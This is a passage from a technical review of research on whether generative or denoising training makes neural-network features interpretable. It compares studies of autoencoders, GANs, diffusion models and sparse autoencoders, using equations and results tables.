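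The method also recovered the known components of artificial images in every test, whether the images were built from single pixels, gratings or Gabor patterns. This is good evidence that the method finds sparse structure where it exists, though nobody tested whether people could predict what the learned features would do.

Sparse coding can support either side of the argument about generation. Olshausen and Field note that the penalty can be read as the negative logarithm of a prior on the coefficients. For $\log(1 + x^2)$, this prior is a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Minimising $E$ then finds the most probable code under a model that generates patches by drawing the coefficients independently and adding up the patterns. The model is linear and its causes are independent and non-Gaussian, as in the two-stroke example.

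Training a sparse coding model does not depend on whether its samples look real. Because the coefficients are independent, a sample would be a jumble of unrelated edges. Learning edge detectors therefore does not require realistic samples, and if sparse coding is counted as regularised reconstruction rather than as a generative model, it does not require a generative objective either.

### Ordinary and denoising autoencoders on the same images

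Vincent and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison in this early work. They trained autoencoders with one hidden layer, a linear decoder and squared error on whitened patches of 12 × 12 pixels from photographs that Olshausen had made available. The filters they published came from networks whose encoder and decoder shared weights, but separate weights gave similar results. They trained each network for 500,000 weight updates at the same learning rate.

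An ordinary autoencoder, trained without noise, learned filters that looked like small blobs when it had 50 units. With 200 units, more than the 144 pixels in a patch, its filters looked random. A 200-unit network trained to recover the clean patch from a copy with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5) learned Gabor-like edge detectors. At small noise levels, the filters still looked like those of the ordinary autoencoder.

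Other kinds of noise also produced edge detectors. Forcing 10% of the pixels to extreme values gave slightly less localised ones, and setting 55% of the pixels to zero gave a mixture of edge detectors and wider gratings. These networks had 100 units, but the researchers found similar filters with 50 and 200. Networks with 50 units learned blobs when trained without noise and edges or gratings when trained with it, so a bottleneck cannot explain the difference.

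In the most useful control, Vincent and colleagues replaced the noise with weight decay. They trained 200-unit autoencoders at ten decay strengths, from 0.0001 to 1. At best, some of the blobs returned, but no setting produced edge detectors, so the noise was doing more than keeping the weights small.

A linear denoiser could not have singled out these filters, because a fully whitened patch has the same variance in every direction, as in the two-stroke example. The edge detectors must depend on the network's nonlinear units and on structure in photographs that variances and correlations do not capture, so they do not contradict Balestriero and LeCun's proof about linear autoencoders.

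In a second experiment, Vincent and colleagues trained autoencoders on MNIST digits with a fraction of the pixels set to zero. All the networks started from the same random weights, which let the researchers follow one unit across noise levels. With no corruption, most filters looked random and a few detected small blobs of ink. At higher noise levels, many more filters had a clear structure, including strokes and parts of digits such as loops. The same unit often changed from a random pattern to a blob and then to a stroke at the same position and angle. The researchers explain that when more pixels are missing, a network has to gather evidence from a wider area.

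These experiments changed the task while keeping the architecture and data fixed, but sparsity was neither equalised nor reported. The researchers themselves judged the filters and published typical examples, but they did not count how many filters were recognisable. The result therefore concerns only the first sense of "interpretable". The denoisers were each trained at a single noise level and were not full generators.

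### Removing noise and reproducing it

Vincent and colleagues then tested whether denoising gave more useful features. They used Hinton's layer-by-layer procedure on networks with three hidden layers. On nine of ten tasks, networks pretrained by denoising made fewer errors than those pretrained by ordinary reconstruction. The difference on standard MNIST, 1.28% against 1.40%, was within the margin of error. On rotated digits with photographic backgrounds, denoising reduced the error rate from 51.9% to 43.8%.

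Stacked RBMs, which are full generative models, did better than the denoisers on four tasks and worse on six. Their clearest advantage was on digits with random backgrounds, where their error rate was 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the denoisers. Vincent and colleagues attribute this to the data matching the RBM's assumption of independent noise in each pixel.

Another control showed that noisy input alone was not enough to improve classification accuracy reliably, and that what the network had to output also mattered. On three digit-recognition tasks, the researchers gave ordinary autoencoders corrupted images as extra training data, so the networks had to reproduce the corruption. This sometimes raised the final classification error and sometimes lowered it slightly. Training networks to remove the same kind of noise lowered the error much more reliably.

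This result weakens the suggestion, based on Pearce and colleagues' classifiers, that noise alone shapes the filters, regardless of what the network has to output. But Vincent and colleagues did not publish filters from the autoencoders that reproduced the noise. If those filters also looked like strokes, exposure to noise would be enough to explain the strokes. Testing this would take few resources.

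The researchers also compared the digits each network produced when they encoded a real digit up to the top layer and then sampled back down to the pixels several times. The ordinary autoencoder produced visibly degraded digits, while the denoising network and the stacked RBMs produced convincing ones. The denoising network restored the missing hole in the loop of a 6, though it sometimes opened a loop in an 8 and made it look like a 3. Denoising led to both better samples and more recognisable filters, as the generative hypothesis predicts, but the noise could have caused both without one causing the other.

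### How denoising makes units sparse

Sparsity is a likely reason that training with noise produces edge detectors. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs. They added Gaussian noise to the input and trained the networks to output the clean image, with no sparsity penalty. As the noise increased, fewer units were active for each image. Many of the filters became Gabor-like, and at higher noise levels they changed to spots with a surround of opposite sign.

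The explanation depends on the activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose that a unit's total input without noise is $-t$, and that the noise adds a normal variable with standard deviation $s$. On average, the noise raises the unit's output by

$$\int_t^\infty \frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-u^2/2s^2}\,(u - t)\,du$$

This is about $0.40s$ at the threshold, where $t = 0$, and less than $0.01s$ at $t = 2s$. A unit well below its threshold therefore blocks nearly all the noise, and training gives units negative offsets that keep them off most of the time. When two units with similar filters are on together, the same noise disturbs both, so training also favours filters that specialise in different parts of the data.

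Small amounts of noise do not have this effect. Bricken and colleagues report that the sensitivity penalty, which is equivalent to very weak noise, produces neither sparse activity nor edge-like filters on its own. Vincent and colleagues likewise found that small noise left the filters shapeless. The units in Vincent's network used a different activation function, which never outputs exactly zero, so the derivation does not carry over directly. Still, that function is nearly flat at both ends, where noise also has little effect.

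The link between denoising and sparsity may extend to deeper networks. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representations of images* (2025) examines a UNet (a convolutional network often used in diffusion models) trained only to remove noise from images. Each image activated a sparse set of channels in the network's middle block.

These findings complicate the plan to match sparsity between networks. If denoising makes filters readable by making units sparse, matching sparsity would remove some of the effect under study. Researchers would therefore need an unmatched comparison to measure the full effect of changing the objective, as well as a matched one to measure what remains after accounting for sparsity. Even if a denoiser did no better than an equally sparse autoencoder, it would still have become sparse without a separate penalty.

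### Convolutional filters with and without noise

Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020), in *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, found a similar effect of noise on images very different from photographs. They compared sparse coding with a convolutional autoencoder on 1,000 information graphics, such as line graphs and bar charts. Both methods applied 128 filters of 16 × 16 pixels every four pixels across the image.

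Without noise, the autoencoder's filters had no meaningful structure. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, several became edge detectors or line segments. A standard deviation of 1.0 also produced recognisable filters, but training became unstable after about 120 passes through the data. The sparse-coding model learned recognisable parts of charts without any noise.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether filters that looked alike behaved alike. They chose two filters from each model, one resembling a red diagonal line and the other a blue one. On a sample chart, the autoencoder's two filters gave nearly identical responses. Both reacted to fine detail almost anywhere, and only slightly more to lines that looked like the filter. The sparse-coding features were active only where the chart matched them. Labelling the autoencoder's filters "red line" and "blue line" would therefore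 have been misleading.

Much of this difference comes from how the two models calculate their activations. The autoencoder compares each filter with the image separately. In sparse coding, features compete to explain the image, so one feature can make a similar one unnecessary. For example, take two patterns of length 1 whose dot product is 0.8, and a patch identical to the first. Separate filters would respond with 1 and 0.8. Sparse coding instead minimises

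$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \Phi a\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |a_i|$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the patterns. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the solution is exactly 0.9 and 0. The two models could have identical filter pictures and still differ in how well the pictures predict their activity.

On one image patch, sparse coding used 5 of its 128 features, while every filter in the autoencoder responded. Across the whole set, the average cross-correlation between activations was 29.5 for sparse coding and 420.8 for the autoencoder. Part of this gap follows from sparsity itself, because features that are mostly zero cannot often be active together. The comparison supports the idea that sparsity and competition help produce readable features, but it does not test a full generative objective, because both models learned by reconstructing images.

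An autoencoder doesn't always need noise or an explicit sparsity penalty to learn Gabor-like filters. In *Discriminatively Boosted Image Clustering with Fully Convolutional Auto-Encoders*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional autoencoder to reconstruct clean MNIST digits and reported such filters in its decoder. They credit *max-pooling*, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of activations, and the matching *unpooling* step in the decoder. With 2 × 2 blocks, unpooling restores one value and sets the other three to zero, so the decoder has to reconstruct each digit from sparse activations.

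Li and colleagues did not train the same network without pooling, so they have not shown that pooling produced the recognisable filters. Their autoencoder also had several layers and a bottleneck of 120 variables for images of 784 pixels, which may have contributed. Still, their result shows that recognisable filters can appear in a network trained only to reconstruct clean images.

| Source | Objective and images | Added constraint | What the filters looked like | Measurements beyond appearance |
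|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Generative (RBM), digits | None | Spots, stroke parts, fingerprints | Classification error of deeper networks |
| Osendorfer and colleagues | Generative (RBM), photographs | Sparsity | Gabor-like | Patch matching |
| Olshausen and Field | Reconstruction, photographs | Sparsity | Localised edges and stripes | Recovery of known components |
| Vincent and colleagues | Reconstruction, photographs | None | Random | None |
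| Vincent and colleagues | Reconstruction, photographs | Bottleneck or weight decay | Blobs | None |
| Vincent and colleagues | Denoising, photographs | Three kinds of noise | Edges and gratings | None |
| Vincent and colleagues | Reconstruction, digits | None | Mostly random, a few blobs | Classification error and samples of deeper networks |
| Vincent and colleagues | Denoising, digits | Missing pixels | Strokes and loops | Classification error and samples of deeper networks |
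| Bricken and colleagues | Denoising, photographs | Gaussian noise | Gabor-like, then spots | Number of active units |
| Kim and colleagues | Reconstruction, charts | None | No meaningful structure | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Denoising, charts | Gaussian noise | Edges and line segments | Selectivity and correlation of responses |
| Kim and colleagues | Reconstruction, charts | Sparsity and competition | Parts of charts | Selectivity and correlation of responses |
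| Li and colleagues | Reconstruction, digits | Pooling and bottleneck | Gabor-like | Clustering accuracy |

### What an edge detector can reveal

None of these researchers asked independent viewers to name the filters or predict their activity. The training images also affect how much we can learn from a recognisable filter. Bricken and colleagues point out that digits consist of strokes, so a Gabor-like filter trained on MNIST may only be a stroke detector suited to that data set. This limits what we can conclude from Li and colleagues' filters and from the digit experiments of Hinton and of Vincent and colleagues. Edge detectors learned from photographs are more informative, because photographs contain much besides lines.

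Edge detectors appear in networks trained on photographs with sparse reconstruction or denoising, in sparse RBMs, and in the first layer of AlexNet, which was trained to classify labeled images. Edges are common enough in photographs to be useful for many tasks, so edge detectors are weak evidence of which objective produced them. Generative training may differ more from the alternatives in deeper layers, which represent objects and their parts.

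## What has been found inside image generators

Some units in the deeper layers of image generators match whole objects, and switching them off can remove those objects from the picture. This makes them better evidence of interpretable features than filters that only look like something recognizable. However, the researchers who found these units did not check whether a similar network trained only to reconstruct images would also contain them.

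### Matching units to objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied Progressive GANs, generators trained on photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, kitchens and churches. Each unit in these generators is a channel, which produces a coarse map of activations across the image. The researchers enlarged this map to the size of the generated image and marked the area where the activation exceeded a threshold. A separate segmentation network outlined the objects in the same image. It could label 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. The score for unit $u$ and concept $c$ is the *intersection over union* (IoU):

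$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum |A_u \cap S_c|}{\sum |A_u \cup S_c|}$$

Here $A_u$ is the marked area, $S_c$ is the area labelled as the concept, and the sums run over many generated images.

One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an overlap score of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. If the area where the unit is active and the area covered by tables are equally large, this score means that about half of each lies inside the other. A unit counted as a match if it scored above 0.05 and classified more than 75% of pixels correctly. For equal areas, a score of 0.05 means an overlap of only about a tenth, so some matches may be loose.

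People could name many of the units too. For each of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator, five to nine people saw the images that activated it most and described the highlighted areas in one or two words. For 201 units (39%), at least half of the answers were the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". The automatic method gave 154 of these units a confident label, and for 149 of them, most raters accepted the label. For one of the other five, people saw mostly sofas in the top 20 images, but across 1,000 images the unit was more often active on ceilings.

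The share of readable units depended heavily on the layer. In the first convolutional layer of a living-room generator, just after the random input, only two units matched anything, in both cases the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts, while units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. The scarcity of matches near the input fits the earlier argument about rotating a latent code.

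### Switching units off and on

A unit that is active wherever a tree appears may not be what draws the tree. To test this, Bau and colleagues changed the activations halfway through the generator and let the remaining layers finish the image. They switched a set of units $U$ off by setting it to zero, giving an image $x_a$, or on by setting it to its typical values where the object is present, giving $x_i$. The effect of the set on object $c$ is

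$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $s_c$ records whether the segmentation network finds the object at a given place. Since objects usually depended on several units, the researchers gave every unit a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights to maximise the effect, and kept the 20 highest.

In a network that generates images of conference rooms, switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. Doing the same for tables and chairs made them smaller or sparser but rarely removed them entirely. Windows were also hard to remove from images of bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned which objects a scene does not need.

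Switching on 20 "door" units at a chosen place in pictures of churches added a door if that place was on a building, and the door's size and style suited the building. The same units could not produce a door in the sky or on a tree. The units are therefore interpretable in the third sense, which concerns intervention, but only in suitable surroundings, a condition that the label "door" leaves out.

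The researchers also looked for units that cause visible flaws. In about ten minutes, they picked out 20 by eye from the images that activated each unit most, then tested their choice by switching them off. On images that strongly activated these units, this lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the random units.

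Bau and colleagues' comparison of three versions of a Progressive GAN supports a link between realistic output and interpretable units. In the second version, the discriminator also received statistics about each batch of images. This version generated more realistic images than the first, and its units matched over 40% more types of object, part and material. The third version also normalised the activations at each pixel, which increased the number of units matching objects by 19%. The number of matching units also rose during training.

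The generative hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the measurement may contribute to it. The segmentation network works poorly on unrealistic images. For an older GAN that generated distorted bedrooms, it gave some units labels such as "sky" and "ground". A generator might therefore gain matching units partly because its images become easier to segment. All three versions were also generative, so the differences between them came from changes to the generator and discriminator.

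### Readable units under different training tasks

An earlier method covered more training tasks, though in networks that take images as input instead of producing them. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the activations of units with labelled photographs covering 1,197 concepts. They marked where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, and called the unit a detector if its best IoU with any concept exceeded 0.04. Their main measure was how many different concepts a layer had detectors for.

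They applied this measure to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained either with labels or on one of ten tasks that needed no labels. Training on labelled images to recognise types of place produced the most detectors. The tasks without labels produced many texture detectors but few object detectors.

Two of those tasks resemble a limited kind of generation because the network must supply missing content, as a denoiser does. One network learned to colour grey photographs, and another learned to predict some channels of an image from the others. Textures dominated in the colouring network, which had almost no colour detectors because it had never received colour as input. Bau and colleagues suggest that units represent the concepts a network needs for its task. If so, drawing a whole living room may require units for sofas, even though texture units are enough for adding colour.

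This comparison did not include a plain autoencoder or a network that generates whole images. The tasks also used different kinds of data, including video and sound. We cannot add the GAN results to this comparison, because the two studies used different concepts, thresholds and networks. This study also measured units that respond to photographs, while the GAN study measured units that produce images.

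The study shows that good performance does not guarantee readable units. The researchers randomly rotated the 256 units of one layer, replacing each unit with a mixture of all of them. The next layer could undo the rotation, so the network computed exactly what it had before. Yet the rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors, which means training had somehow aligned the original units with nameable concepts.

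Some of this alignment depended on training conditions other than the task. Removing dropout from a network that classified places led to fewer object detectors and more texture detectors. Adding *batch normalisation*, which rescales each layer's activations during training, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the units to rotate during training. When they removed the fully connected layers and tripled the number of units in the last convolutional layer, the network had many more detectors and nearly the same accuracy. These results support the rival view, and they mean that a matched comparison must also hold normalisation and dropout constant.

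### Searching for directions in the latent space

A generator may have interpretable directions that combine several latent variables, even if no single variable is interpretable. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, Voynov and Babenko (2020) searched for such directions without labels, assuming that moving along one should change images in a distinctive way.

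Their method leaves the generator $G$ unchanged and trains two other components. One is a matrix $A$ whose columns are the candidate directions $a_1, \dots, a_K$. The other is a network that receives a pair of images, $G(z)$ and $G(z + \varepsilon a_k)$, and predicts which direction $k$ separates them and how large the step $\varepsilon$ was. Training adjusts both components to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{class}}(k, \hat{k}) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon|\right]$$

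The first term penalises wrong guesses about the direction, so it favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. Without the second term, some directions turned every image into the same picture, which made them easy to recognise but useless.

Eleven assessors, all with a background in machine learning or computer vision, then judged the directions. For each direction, an assessor saw how ten random images changed along it and answered whether the effect was consistent and whether it changed a single factor that was easy to interpret. A direction counted as interpretable only if both answers were yes. The table gives the average share of directions judged interpretable, with random directions and the generator's own latent variables as controls.

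| Directions | Digits (MNIST) | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | ImageNet photographs (BigGAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Individual latent variables | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Found by the search | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

In the first three generators, individual latent variables were no more interpretable than random directions, as the argument about rotating a Gaussian code would suggest. In BigGAN they were more interpretable, probably because it splits its latent code into pieces and feeds each piece to a different layer, so rotating the code would change what the network can compute. If so, the difference comes from BigGAN's architecture rather than from adversarial training, since all four generators were GANs.

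The search helped greatly with digits but hardly at all with celebrity faces, where random directions did almost as well. Directions with distinctive effects were not always interpretable. For anime faces, the second network identified the correct direction 99% of the time, but only 26% of the directions passed the human test. It also identified random directions 85% of the time, although none of those passed.

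For BigGAN, the assessors also sorted the interpretable directions by type. Most of the random directions changed the image's geometry, all by zooming in or out. The search found more varied directions, including one that turned the background white and left the main object unchanged. Voynov and Babenko used that direction to make training data for a network that separates objects from backgrounds, and the network performed competitively on real photographs.

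These results show that adversarial generators contain some readable directions, but the search favors directions that produce distinctive changes. Researchers could run the same search on an autoencoder's decoder, starting from the codes of real images. Without that comparison, we do not know how much the generative objective contributed to the directions' readability.

### Sparse channels in a denoiser

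Diffusion models allow a cleaner look at the effect of the objective when they receive no labels or text. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, trained a UNet on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, using only squared error at many noise levels. (This is the network of *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representations of images*, another title of the same paper.) To summarise the activity of a layer, they averaged each channel over the image and measured the sparsity of the resulting vector $a$ with

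$$\frac{\|a\|_1^2}{d\,\|a\|_2^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of channels. If a quarter of the channels are equally active and the rest are off, the result is 0.25. In the middle block, which has 512 channels, typical values were between about 0.2 and 0.3. Activity became less sparse in the layers leading up to this block and more sparse within it and afterwards. The researchers conclude that the early layers extract patterns and the later ones suppress channels that mainly carry noise.

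Some channels in the middle block were active for most images and were difficult to interpret. The others were active for only a few images, and those that activated them most had something obvious in common. One channel's top images showed dog faces, another's showed birds on branches, and a third's were symmetrical from left to right. The researchers identified these patterns themselves, looking only at the images that activated each channel most.

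They also grouped images by their average channel activity. Images in a group shared a layout and similar details but often showed different kinds of object. For example, the groups separated dogs by pose but not by breed.

When the network's input contains almost no noise, the best output is the input itself, and average activity in the middle block falls towards zero. A UNet has *skip connections*, which carry activations from early layers straight to later ones, so it can pass a clean image along without using its deepest features. The same network represents image structure when it has to remove noise and largely stops doing so when copying would suffice. This supports the first step of the generative argument, but with two limits. An autoencoder with a bottleneck has no skip connections around it, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues did not train a second copy of the network only to reconstruct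 clean images, so we do not know what features it would have learned.

### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

Larger diffusion models have many more features than channels, and most researchers look for these features with SAEs. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi trained SAEs on activations from version 1.4 of *Stable Diffusion*, a widely used model that generates images from text prompts. They ran 1.5 million prompts and collected activations from three blocks that combine image activations with the text. They trained separate SAEs for the start, middle and end of denoising.

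To label the features, the researchers generated images from 40,000 other prompts and used existing vision models to outline and name the objects. They gave a feature an object's name if the feature's active area overlapped the object with an IoU above 0.5. They could then use the labels to predict where the objects named in a new prompt would appear. At the first denoising step, when the model's output showed nothing recognisable, predictions from the middle block reached an IoU of about 0.26 with the finished image. Not all of that score reflects information in the features, because a rule that always guessed the centre of the image would also score above zero. The layout was mostly settled by the middle of the process.

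Tinaz and colleagues also changed images by adding a feature's direction $f_c$ to the activations, $\tilde{a} = a + \beta f_c$, where $\beta$ sets the strength. To place a bee, a book or a dog in one quarter of the image, they added its features there and subtracted them elsewhere. This worked early in generation but not in the middle or at the end. Adding a feature for cartoons or paintings throughout the image changed the layout without producing the style early on, changed the style while preserving the layout in the middle, and affected only small textures at the end. They illustrated these effects with example images. A name such as "cartoon" therefore predicts a feature's effect only for part of the generation process.

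An earlier study by Surkov and colleagues used SDXL Turbo, a model that can generate an image in a single step. According to Tinaz and colleagues, the researchers trained SAEs on the changes that certain text-related blocks made to the activations. They then had a vision-language model summarise what a few dozen images that activated each feature had in common. They found the features highly interpretable and could use them to alter the generated images. Text prompts may explain part of the interpretability in both studies, because a model learns from captions which objects and styles people name. Tinaz and colleagues also found that features predicted the layout more accurately with the prompt than without it.

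All of these features were found with SAEs, which are themselves trained by reconstruction. A readable SAE feature shows that the generator holds some information in a direction that a simple decoder can use, but not that generative training made the generator's own units readable. The SAE's sparsity requirement may have separated the feature from the rest. Some features also seem to be artifacts of the SAE. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only at the corners or edges of an image, regardless of its content, and suggest that the SAE uses them to reduce its reconstruction error.

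Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, show how much the features depend on the way an SAE measures this error. They recorded activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points in the denoising process and trained one SAE on the whole sequence. They trained a second SAE on the part of each activation that a linear function of the previous one could not predict. Suppose that something appears at the third point and then stays. The first SAE receives the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, while the second receives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The transformation is reversible, so both sequences hold the same information. Training on the second is equivalent to training on the original activations $a$ with the error

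$$(a - \hat{a})^\top M\,(a - \hat{a})$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the reconstruction and the matrix $M$ gives more weight to errors in the changes between points.

Both SAEs had 3,840 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. The SAE trained on changes explained more of the variance in the changes than the ordinary SAE (31% compared with 18%), but less of the variance in the activations (47% compared with 58%). Its features were also more specific in time. For 59% of them, at least three fifths of the squared change fell between two neighbouring points, compared with 37% for the ordinary SAE. The generator and the sparsity were the same, so these differences came from the choice of reconstruction error alone. The same generator can therefore seem to contain persistent or brief features, depending on how researchers extract them.

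### Identical images from different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found pairs of networks that produce the same image but have dissimilar features. This is evidence that producing a realistic image does not by itself lead a network to sensible features. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the image, and any unit's activations across all the pixels can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

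One network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. One of the pictures visitors bred was a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged its network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, to output the same colours at every pixel.

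The two networks draw identical-looking skulls in very different ways. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchworks that become symmetrical only at the output layer, and changing any weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because those pieces interfere with unrelated parts of the picture.

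The researchers still found the trained network disorganised when they applied principal component analysis to the units and when they changed the weights in random directions. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images. They chose the published weight changes to show both networks at their best, and released the full set so that others could check how typical the published ones were.

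The result counts against the hypothesis because it shows that even a perfect output does not determine a network's features. But neither network had a generative objective in the sense of modelling a distribution. The trained one learned to reproduce a fixed target, which is closer to reconstruction. The other came from a long series of human choices. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which uses the same kind of pairs, explains that Picbreeder favours networks in which small changes produce variations that people find compelling. The comparison is therefore between two ways of finding weights, and human taste may have selected the readable features.

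Fitting one image also creates much less need for shared features than learning a distribution does. The trained network was given every pixel of the skull, so it could learn the left and right halves separately without any error. Now suppose a generator must draw many faces, with ten equally common eye colours. If it generated each eye's colour independently, nine faces in ten would have mismatched eyes, and any objective that compared its samples with real faces would penalise this. The colours of the two eyes must therefore depend on shared information. Even then, the generator could process that information in two disconnected sets of units, one for each eye, and still reproduce the distribution of faces perfectly.

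Kumar and colleagues compare the skull image to everything a large model can do, with each pixel standing for one of the model's outputs. On this reading, the trained network has learned its whole domain but is still disorganised. The analogy does not cover new cases, because the network has no untrained inputs on which using separate rules for the skull's two halves could cause errors.

It is uncertain how far GANs share this problem. They are also trained by gradient descent, yet people agreed on a name for 39% of the units in one layer, so gradient descent does not always produce unreadable units. But a nameable unit can still belong to a fractured representation. In one layer of a living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas. Matching units to objects cannot show whether those 65 represent different parts and styles of sofa or separately repeat the same work.

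### The missing autoencoder

None of these studies compared a generator with a plain autoencoder of the same design. The colouring and channel-prediction networks in *Network Dissection* were the closest to plain autoencoders, but they had to predict content missing from their input. Kumar and colleagues' trained networks reproduced an image from coordinates and did not learn to encode images. Yeung and colleagues compared two reconstruction errors, but used them to study an already trained generator.

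Researchers could use the generator of a Progressive GAN as the decoder of an autoencoder, then match its units to objects and switch them off in the same way. However, autoencoders trained with squared error often produce blurred images, which the segmentation network might fail to label. When matching units to objects, researchers could avoid this problem by outlining objects in the original photographs instead of the reconstructions. To measure the effect of switching units off, they would still have to recognise objects in the decoder's output. People who did not know which network had produced an image might do this more reliably than a segmentation network trained on sharp photographs.

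## Latent codes tested with people and with metrics

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) included a plain autoencoder, which the studies of image generators did not, but they tested only latent codes. They asked people to control the autoencoder and a VAE with the same layers and the same number of latent variables. People did better with the VAE on simple synthetic data, but about equally well with both on handwritten digits.

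### Matching an image with sliders

In this task, a participant sees two images from the same decoder. One is a fixed target, and the other changes as the participant moves a slider for each latent variable. The aim is to make the two images match. For digits, the distance between them was

$$d(x, x') = 1 - \frac{|x \cap x'|}{|x \cup x'|}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the sets of pixels that are on in each image. A distance of 0.25 or less, which is an overlap of at least 75%, counted as a match. The synthetic data required 90% agreement. Since the decoder also produced the target, a match was always possible. Participants could give up after 30 seconds of active effort, or 45 seconds for digits.

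The main measure is the share of targets that people matched. The researchers also recorded the time taken, how far the sliders moved, how difficult people found the task, and the squared difference between the images, added up over time. This accumulated error helps distinguish people who understand the sliders from those who match the target by luck. Someone who knows that one slider controls width and another controls slant can set each of them once, while someone who doesn't has to keep adjusting sliders and watching the score.

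Ross and colleagues used the dSprites, MNIST and Sinelines data sets. Each Sinelines example is a line plus a sine wave, drawn as a graph of 64 values. For dSprites and Sinelines, they added a benchmark decoder whose code consisted of the true factors, such as position or slope. For MNIST, they added InfoGAN and a *β-TCVAE*, which is a VAE with an extra penalty on statistical dependence between its latent variables. They also trained a version of the β-TCVAE that received the digit's label as a separate variable.

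For each synthetic data set, 15 online workers did the task with all three networks, while for MNIST a separate group of 15 did it with each network. All the networks in the table had five latent variables, and the autoencoder and VAE shared an architecture on every data set.

| Data | Network | Targets matched | Difficulty (1–7) | Accumulated error (thousands) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
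| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 | 55.8 | 6.5 |
| dSprites | VAE | 51% | 6.2 | 60.1 | 8.1 |
| dSprites | True factors | 75% | 4.2 | 23.6 | 8.9 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 34% | 5.9 | 163.5 | 0.6 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 63% | 4.1 | 59.6 | 3.3 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 83% | 4.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | Plain autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 | 15.7 | 15.5 |
| MNIST | VAE | 40% | 5.9 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
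| MNIST | InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 | 21.3 | Not reported |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 | 16.0 | 25.4 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE with labels | 73% | 3.4 | 6.3 | 20.8 |

The results for synthetic data favour the VAE, although its accumulated error on dSprites was no better than the autoencoder's. On MNIST, the only one of the three data sets not designed around known factors, the VAE had almost no advantage. Penalising dependence between variables seems to have helped more than the standard VAE objective did, and adding labels helped further. This fits the rival view that particular constraints make a code readable, but the β-TCVAE is also a generative model, and nobody tested its penalty on a plain autoencoder.

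### Reasons for caution about the comparison

Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they required a p-value below 0.00011. The difference in matched targets between the autoencoder and the VAE did not meet this threshold on either dSprites (p = 0.0009) or Sinelines (p = 0.002). The threshold is very strict for a comparison that follows directly from the hypothesis, so these results are still reasonable evidence of a difference between the particular networks tested.

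The VAE may also have been easier to control because it could draw a smaller range of images. Its reconstruction error was higher than the autoencoder's on all three data sets, which suggests that its code kept less detail. A person trying sliders at random would then find a match sooner. Ross and colleagues argue that this cannot explain all their results. For example, the β-TCVAE with labels reconstructed digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE without them, yet people matched more targets using the version with labels. The smaller range of images could still help explain why the VAE was easier to control than the autoencoder.

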